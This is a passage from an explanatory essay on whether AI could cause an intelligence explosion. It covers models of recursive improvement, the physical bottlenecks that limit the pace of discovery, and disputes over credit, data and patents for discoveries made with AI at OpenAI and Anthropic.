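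Tasks that AI cannot do would also hold back the rest. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the remainder at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could still lead to explosive progress. They add that nobody has measured which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the others.

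### How long each round takes

If Chan and colleagues' ever-shorter doublings continued forever, they would take 19 months in total, and software quality would then be infinite. The researchers treat this as a sign that the equation has broken down. The philosopher Toby Ord found a more specific fault in models of this kind. In his paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the crucial quantity is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes.

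If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds. For that to happen, the rounds have to shorten toward zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Chalmers's speed explosion depends on this kind of halving.

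Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably stop producing gains unless the slower ones kept up. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can now last three months or more, far longer than their ninth doubling, which takes two weeks. Developers could shorten this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

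Progress could be fast without becoming infinite. Ord describes an intelligence explosion that starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, which would be enough to make discoveries in other fields seem sudden.

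If Ord is right, it is also hard to tell from early data how far an explosion will go. A process whose monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20, then 30, and so on never reaches infinity, even though its early months might suggest that it will. Measuring r over a short period has a similar weakness, because r could change later. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times.

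### Why the date would stay uncertain

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall this forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* before asking how precisely anyone could date an intelligence explosion, even with the right equation.

In their model, ideas arrive at random. Each one improves software by a fixed percentage, and better software makes the next idea likely to come sooner. An explosion still happens if r is above 1 and never happens otherwise, but its date becomes a matter of chance. The spread depends on whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few large ones. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, Li and colleagues obtained these results:

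| Improvement from each idea | Average time to explosion | Range covering 90 percent of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

Thousands of small delays and speedups nearly average out, but one slow breakthrough can delay everything that follows. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical idea in AI research is.

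The time left before the explosion stays just as hard to predict, in percentage terms, as the explosion gets closer. If each idea doubles software quality, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and nine times out of ten it will be between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time would therefore have to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts with an expected wait of 4.5 months, which would already be too late for the government to have that chance.

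An observer might not notice the acceleration early either. Li and colleagues considered an ideal observer who sees every idea arrive and knows how fast ideas came at the start. If each idea improves software quality by 1 percent, this observer needs about 6.6 months to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5 percent risk of error either way, which leaves ten months on average before the explosion. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs 17 months and has less than two left. Real observers see product releases and company reports rather than every idea, so they would probably do worse.

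Not knowing r adds far more uncertainty than chance does. Li and colleagues chose a probability distribution for r to match one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. Under that distribution, r has a 74 percent chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the typical wait is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r barely above 1, where progress accelerates so gradually that for years it looks like ordinary growth.

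### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also estimates that AI systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early that year. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers.

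All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. The figures also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. If that 26 percent took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what AI produces. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers also had more computing power over the period and that people still direct the work.

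METR, an independent research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete about half the time, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems would be able to handle research projects lasting several months. But the trend does not show how much of the acceleration came from AI's own contribution to research. Ord adds that a system could eventually complete tasks of any length on METR's test and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

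AI systems also still fail at some ordinary research work. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Tom Cunningham and colleagues studied what AI would have to do before progress could accelerate without growth in human labour or computing power for training. Chan and colleagues, citing the 2026 paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that productivity gains from AI have not reached that point but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which current rules don't require companies to disclose.

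### Research on AI or on everything else

A company with millions of AI researchers would have to divide them between improving AI and other work, such as studying drugs or materials. In Li and colleagues' model, if half the workforce always does other work, the explosion takes about 2.6 times as long to arrive. If that share instead rises as AI improves, reaching 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable, the explosion never comes and AI improves at a steady exponential rate.

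The company might gain more by waiting to assign AI researchers to other fields. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the research workforce doubles nine times in 17 months, growing to about 500 times its original size. A developer that believed those figures would have good reason to put nearly all its AI researchers to work on AI at first. Discoveries in medicine, materials and other fields would then come later than they could have, and many would arrive at about the same time.

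## Which discoveries would still be slow?

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover and builders to finish a factory. The argument's third premise is that such delays would not cancel the gain from a faster search. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this premise when they forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, so their calculation is a good place to test it.

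### How much thinking a century of progress takes

They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much. It grows when AI systems become more efficient, because the same chips can then run more of them, and when companies add chips. In early 2025, efficiency was rising about tenfold a year and the supply of chips for running AI 2.5-fold, so research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and the chip supply doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year. Over ten years, that multiplies efficiency by about 10,000, the chip supply by about 1,000, and research effort by about ten million.

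A century of progress in a decade would need far less than that, about 620 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so ten times the usual pace takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many of them. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace would require research effort to grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4, or about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

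Up to this point, the calculation treats research as pure thought. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse bring in experiments by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending in the United States. If laboratories don't grow at all, thinking has to increase 80-fold to reach ten times the usual pace, and then by 57 percent a year to stay there. The total increase over the decade is about 7,400-fold, less than the 10,000-fold they allow for.

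But this formula sets no limit on research effort, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. It is a special case, with ρ equal to zero, of the formula economists use for labour and computing power in AI research. A negative ρ would set a limit. If ρ were −0.5 and laboratories did not grow, unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 11-fold. A 620-fold rise would require ρ above about −0.19.

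In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider experiments that have to happen one after another, a point they credit to Philip Trammell. They suppose that the rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because researchers run out of useful work that can be done in parallel. Ten million times as many researchers would then speed up progress about 13-fold, and 10,000 times as many only eightfold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this model "the case no longer seems clear". Their forecast therefore depends less on the number of AI researchers than on how many experiments thinking can replace and how fast laboratories can grow.

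### What intelligence cannot speed up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the pace of the physical world would be one limit on millions of AI systems, even if each were cleverer than a Nobel laureate. Bacteria take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and scientists often need one result before they can plan the next experiment.

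A lack of data can also stop a clever researcher. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that generated scientific ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts stopped taking it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between concepts. At some stage, a new measurement may be more useful than another round of thinking.

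In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin any forecast. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. But in many fields, people may be far from the limit of how well events can be forecast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) points out that the best participants in a forecasting tournament predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

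Human rules add delays too. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have occurred because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. People can change such rules, unlike the laws of physics, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

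Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments depend on the results of others. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time.

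One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. He says that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In 1987, though, they had noticed only a strange pattern of repeated DNA. Experiments first showed in 2007 that CRISPR helps bacteria fight viruses, and the editing tool followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, gene editing with CRISPR was not an overlooked idea, because biologists had not yet done the experiments it depended on.

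### The slowest part of a project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the slow part of a calculation limits the gain from speeding up the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule to people working with AI. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
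|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If experiments take up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thinking and routine mathematical work make up about 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so a decade of progress there might take a year.

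Drug development would speed up much less. As a rough illustration, suppose a company spends five years finding a drug and testing it on cells and animals, then eight years on human trials and approval. If AI finished the first stage instantly, the drug would arrive in eight years instead of thirteen, or 1.6 times as fast. If two of the first five years were laboratory work that could not go any faster, the drug would arrive in ten years, or 1.3 times as fast.

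Finding a better drug could save more time. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. If half of patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent. It needs only about 20 per group if the drug raises recovery to 90 percent.

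Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year could be enough for other highly effective drugs. If laboratory work took two years and trials took one, the drug in the example would take three years instead of thirteen. But a small trial would miss rare side effects, and testing whether a treatment slows ageing might take decades unless researchers find an early sign that it works.

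Amdahl's rule describes a single project, but AI could also start many more projects at once. If a thousand new drugs entered eight-year trials together, the burst of discoveries would still come all at once, eight years later. A shortage of hospitals, patients or inspectors would spread it out. If hospitals could start only a hundred of these trials a year, the last would begin in the tenth year.

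### Getting more from each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thinking to design the most useful ones. Good design can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Instead of testing them one by one, a chemist could give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the corresponding digit of the right compound's number is 1; otherwise it is 0. The chemist can therefore identify the compound with ten tests, all run at once.

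This works only if the compounds do not interfere with one another, and nobody could test drugs on patients this way. The page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a more ambitious method, in which an AI could order a single bacterium with the genes to produce every drug it wanted to test. That might save many laboratory orders, but somebody would first have to get such a bacterium to work.

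Simulation can replace some experiments. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that a well-tested simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone makes them. But researchers have to compare the simulation with measurements to know where they can trust it, so simulations are likely to save the most time in well-measured areas and the least in areas nobody has studied.

More laboratories could run more experiments at once. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI researchers could hire contract laboratories, which biotechnology companies already use for preclinical and clinical work. But extra laboratories cannot shorten a series of steps when each depends on the one before it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell suggests that an accurate simulation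 of a factory's production line could partly overcome this limit by letting engineers test many changes at once.

Robots could eventually build and staff the laboratories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that with plenty of AI to direct the work, robots building other robots could double their number in about a year. If physical research capacity also doubled every year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation implies that this alone would eventually raise technological growth to about 6.5 percent a year, five times the usual rate. But people would have to build the first robots, and the paper accepts that some technologies may not speed up until this industrial growth is under way.

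### Which fields would speed up most

How long a discovery takes to check and put to use depends on the field. Mathematics and much of software would speed up first, because computers can check the results. One example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a table of the best known networks for 126 combinations of these limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of the 126 combinations. Data for earlier years are incomplete and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase, but a burst of discoveries could look much like this.

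Software takes longer to develop when its mistakes can hurt people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved through repeated practice, but cars can't safely practice by crashing. They also describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn the doctor.

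Chips and materials come next, because engineers can do much of the design on a computer but eventually have to make something. In a hypothetical chip project from Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), making one design step 20 times as fast speeds up the whole project by only 23.5 percent. That implies the step took a fifth of the time, so eliminating it would raise the gain to 25 percent. Engineers still have to verify the design, manufacture the chip and test it. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version. For materials, DeBardeleben imagines AI proposing 10,000 candidates and using simulations to cut them to 40. The laboratory then chooses six to make but has instrument time for only two.

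Medicine is usually slower because human bodies take time to respond and trials have to protect patients. But a very effective vaccine can be ready in less than a year, while a new chip that needs a new factory could take several years.

Discoveries about social institutions would probably be the slowest. An AI could prove within hours that a voting rule has some desirable property, but learning whether voters trust the rule would take several elections. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. Even when people accept a new technology, they may have to reorganise their work before it helps much. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and retrain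 workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy. This is stronger evidence that the benefits would spread slowly than that discoveries would come slowly. A single laboratory or army can adopt an idea without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Human attention

People would also have to decide which proposals to test and which results to act on. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare technological progress at ten times the usual speed to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development before the next one arrived.

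Suppose AI systems produce a million proposals a year, 1 percent of them good, and a thousand experts each judge one a day for 250 days. Together the experts can judge a quarter of the proposals. If they choose at random, they will see about 2,500 of the 10,000 good ones. If AI can rank the proposals well enough to put 90 percent of the good ones in the top quarter, and the experts read that quarter, they will see 9,000.

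Current methods for ranking scientific hypotheses may not be very good. In one test that DeBardeleben cites, the best method was still far from reliable, even though the hypotheses came from published work. A method that learns from experts' past choices could also put the ideas those experts tend to overlook at the bottom.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable AI would make it easier to judge ideas as well as propose them. He accepts this for any judgement that needs only reasoning. A computer can already check a proof written in Lean, for example, even if no mathematician fully understands it. But reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, and he thinks an accountable person or institution still has to accept the risk of acting on a result. People could let AI decide whether to act on a result too, which would save time but make mistakes harder to catch.

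### What could arrive in a burst

Proofs, algorithms and some software could go from idea to finished discovery quickly, and so could simple devices made from common materials. A weaver could have tried the flying shuttle, for example, within a day. An AI with access to a workshop could test many such devices in a few weeks, although the history of invention suggests that few are left to find.

New uses for existing drugs would take longer. A machine might pick out thousands of connections like Swanson's from medical journals in a day, but researchers would still have to test each one on patients. Companies already make these drugs and doctors know many of their side effects, so researchers could fairly quickly show that a treatment works if it helps within weeks. Testing a treatment for dementia would take years, even if the idea behind it were just as easy to find.

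During a burst of discovery, most new kinds of drugs, materials and scientific instruments could only be proposed. They would come into use in batches, as laboratories and factories had room for them. Out-of-reach ideas that depend on a new instrument would have to wait until somebody had built it and collected enough data.

Institutional reforms could take the longest to adopt. Aristotle could have explained the randomised trial, one of Tabarrok's examples, in a few minutes, but using it would have required physicians to let chance decide which patients to treat.

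## Who controls a discovery made with AI?

The argument's fourth premise is that whoever controls the AI would get its discoveries first. That control can be split among several parties. The owner of the computers decides who may use them, the developer decides who may use the model, and an employee or paying customer often chooses the question. Later, a patent holder can stop others from using an invention, and a government can order an inventor to keep it secret. Much of what outsiders know about how these parties deal with one another comes from a few discoveries in 2026, two of which ended in public disputes.

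### A rumour about a Millennium problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it solved the problem. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents (copies of a model that can use tools and message one another) took some 50 hours to settle an easier question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to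 Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents solved it on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour was wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had spent months on related problems and proved that the equations for fluids without viscosity can break down, again with a smooth outside force. This was a step towards Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved it. They published their results hours before OpenAI's announcement.

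Buckmaster spoke twice on 6 September with Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, and the two disagree about what Bubeck wanted. Buckmaster said in a public statement that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Bubeck denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from the authorship of his own work, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. He admitted saying that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic.

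Both men therefore describe a proposed paper on OpenAI's proof that would have left Alpöge out. They disagree about whether Bubeck asked for anything more. Bubeck also asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for his words but said he had been asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended his team's conduct. TNW has not independently verified either account.

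Another question is whether OpenAI's model drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The two had built on a method of adding an outside force that Diego Córdoba developed with Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock" at OpenAI's result. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. The official problem also has versions that allow an outside force, and OpenAI had given each version to a separate group of agents, so the model could have reached the forced version without anyone's drafts.

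Even on OpenAI's account, a false rumour was enough to set thousands of agents working on a problem. News that a rival has solved a problem has always encouraged other researchers, but they used to need months or years to catch up. A developer with spare computers can find out within days whether its own model can do the same. Researchers who want to keep a discovery to themselves may therefore have to hide that they are close to one.

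Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said on a call that the effort cost "millions of dollars", more than the million-dollar prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem. If OpenAI can produce ten trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, this was about 1.3 percent of one day's output. The comparison is rough, because a newer model may cost more to run. Still, few mathematics departments could spend millions of dollars on a single problem, while OpenAI used only a small part of its capacity and could move that capacity to another problem without applying for a grant.

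### What a customer gives away

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions and said he got no answer. He also said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI first wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include mid-August, when the pair made their main advance.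 OpenAI has not shown outsiders the evidence for either statement.

According to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, OpenAI trains on conversations from individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on data from business accounts or from programmers who connect to its models directly. TNW noted that nobody had said which plans the pair used, and that the agents' logs could help settle the matter.

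Two weeks later, Anthropic faced a similar complaint over a discovery in biology. About 950 Claude agents had searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to study further. An agent noticed that one of these genes, found in viruses that infect bacteria, was next to a row of short DNA repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Anthropic named it ART and said its function was still unknown, though early experiments suggested that scientists might be able to program it.

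The enzyme was already known from earlier studies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

A University of Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years. An expert there said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denies that the finding came from the group's work.

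Independent discovery is a plausible explanation, because a Stanford team had also described a comparable but distinct system. Several groups seem to have been pursuing similar ideas. But if the Copenhagen account is right, ART was unpublished rather than overlooked. A company that can run a search in 21 hours may often find what a small laboratory is preparing to publish, and whoever publishes first usually gets most of the credit.

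Neither dispute has produced public evidence that a developer took a customer's idea. Both are hard to settle because the developer holds the logs and the training data. Customers who send their best ideas to a rival's computers have to rely on a contract and that rival's promises.

### Who decided when to announce

Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge worked on fluids in a personal capacity. Bubeck said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, and that Alpöge's posts made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's. The Riemann proof was more clearly a company matter. Alpöge used a non-public version of Claude and asked his chief executive, Dario Amodei, before announcing the result.

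By his account, he had the proof late on Sunday 15 November 2026. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading that Thursday, and he messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce the proof, according to an Associated Press report cited by Mint. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that he had a constraint to respect and that Anthropic's leaders agreed with him about what to do. He published the proof on his personal website on Friday, the day after trading began.

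Alpöge did not explain the constraint. inSüdthüringen's *Einen Tag nach Börsengang* infers from his statement that he waited to avoid influencing the company's valuation. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and rejected what he called the obvious cynical view of it. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

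The employee who had the discovery did not feel free to announce it without asking. A five-day delay could matter a great deal for a discovery that moves markets, though it matters little for a theorem. The proof does not seem to have raised Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by the following Tuesday the shares had fallen from an issue price of $83 to as low as $76, amid worries about spending on data centres.

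OpenAI had more control over its October release. It chose both the problems and the results to publish. Outsiders could check and extend the Lean proofs, but they could not use the model or find out how it did on the problems OpenAI left out.

Suppose one of those problems had led to a quick way of factoring very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. OpenAI could have kept the method secret, with good reason, or told one government and not another, and nobody outside the company would have known that it had a decision to make.

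Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, objected to this kind of control in a letter of 11 September. They called the companies' goals "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They wrote that for mathematicians, solving problems is only a means to understanding. They also thought that whether the technology helped or damaged their field would depend largely on the decisions of those who control it, as BNT's *Математици изразиха загриженост относно „разрушителния ефект“ на изкуствения интелект* reports.

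### Patents need a human inventor

Anyone can use a theorem once it is public, because patents do not cover mathematical truths. In the United States they do not cover natural DNA sequences either, so nobody could patent ART there just for finding it. Somebody who developed a gene-editing tool from it could patent the tool, and such patents can be very valuable. The University of California and the Broad Institute fought for about a decade over who first invented the use of CRISPR in plant and animal cells.

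Most patent offices require the inventor to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the American appeals court for patent cases ruled that an inventor must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The appeals court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI.

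In February 2024 the US patent office issued guidance that made inventorship of AI-assisted inventions depend on whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and said it regards AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software. A person who uses AI can still be the inventor if they conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

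This rule is easy to apply when a chemist designs a molecule and uses AI to predict its properties. It is harder when the chemist asks for a drug that blocks a certain protein and the model returns the molecule, because wanting a result is not the same as conceiving a way to get it. Patent examiners generally accept the inventors named on an application, so the question may come up only years later, when a competitor tries to invalidate a valuable patent.

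A competitor could then quote the developer's own publicity. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bubeck told Alpöge that OpenAI's model had worked with "very little human input", although Buckmaster disputes this. Such claims make a model look impressive, but they would weaken a patent application for anything the model invented.

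The British and European positions are similar. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in 2023, holding that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine, DABUS, did not entitle him to a patent. But it noted that he had not argued that he was the inventor and DABUS his tool. The European Patent Office's board of appeal rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor. Requiring a human inventor may do little more than encourage people to emphasise their own part in an invention.

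### Contracts, secrets and governments

Developers' standard terms generally give customers the output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use assigned to the user whatever rights the company had in the output, "if any". Anthropic's commercial terms likewise gave outputs to the customer. OpenAI also warned that other users might receive similar answers, so a customer can own an answer that other people also have.

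Employees usually have a weaker claim. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, lets employees keep inventions they make on their own time without their employer's equipment, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or research. If the employer builds AI that does research in every field, that exception could cover almost any invention.

A developer can also negotiate a share of what its customers discover. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices based on results would let the company share in the value it helped create. She named drug discovery as one field where this might happen. A hypothetical 2 percent royalty on a drug with sales of $5 billion a year would bring the developer $100 million a year, even if it neither made nor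 owned the discovery, and the drug company would still pay for the trials.

A company can keep a discovery as a trade secret instead of publishing it. Trade secrecy requires no human inventor and has no fixed time limit. American law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not protect against a competitor who finds the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product apart.

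Better AI would make such secrets harder to keep. If rivals have a 10 percent chance each year of finding the same thing, the secret has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years (0.9^5). If faster searching raises the yearly chance to 50 percent, the secret's chance of lasting that long falls to 3 percent. That gives a company more reason to apply for a patent, which lasts twenty years from the filing date and can be enforced even against people who find the idea on their own. But the company has to publish the invention and name a human inventor.

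Governments can override some of these choices, but only for discoveries they know about. The US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security, and several thousand such orders are in force in most years. The federal government can also use a patented invention without permission, though the owner can then claim compensation. If federal money paid for the research, the government usually gets a free licence and can in some circumstances make the owner license others. It cannot force such licensing when a developer makes a discovery with its own money.

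### If a machine could have thought of it

An invention qualifies for a patent only if it is new and would not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once researchers commonly use inventive machines, the test should be what would be obvious to such a machine. Under that test, fewer inventions would qualify as the machines improved, until almost none did.

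A court would have to choose a machine and decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model finds a certain invention in 3 percent of independent attempts. In a hundred attempts, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding the invention at least once (1 − 0.97^100). That probability alone doesn't determine whether the invention is legally obvious. American courts ask, among other things, whether a skilled person would have had a reasonable expectation of success, and a company that can afford a hundred attempts might well have that expectation.

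The AI model that an ordinary researcher is assumed to have matters even more. Patent offices judge obviousness by what such a researcher could have done at the filing date, or just before it. If ordinary researchers have only public models, an invention from a much better internal model may easily count as non-obvious, even if the next public release would find it in an afternoon. A developer a few months ahead could then file for thousands of patents that last twenty years. The requirement for a human inventor might stop some of them, but a company could assign employees to study the model's proposals and develop them into inventions of their own.

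If courts compared inventions with the best internal models instead, they would need to know what those models could do. Some applicants would lose patents because of models they had never been able to use.

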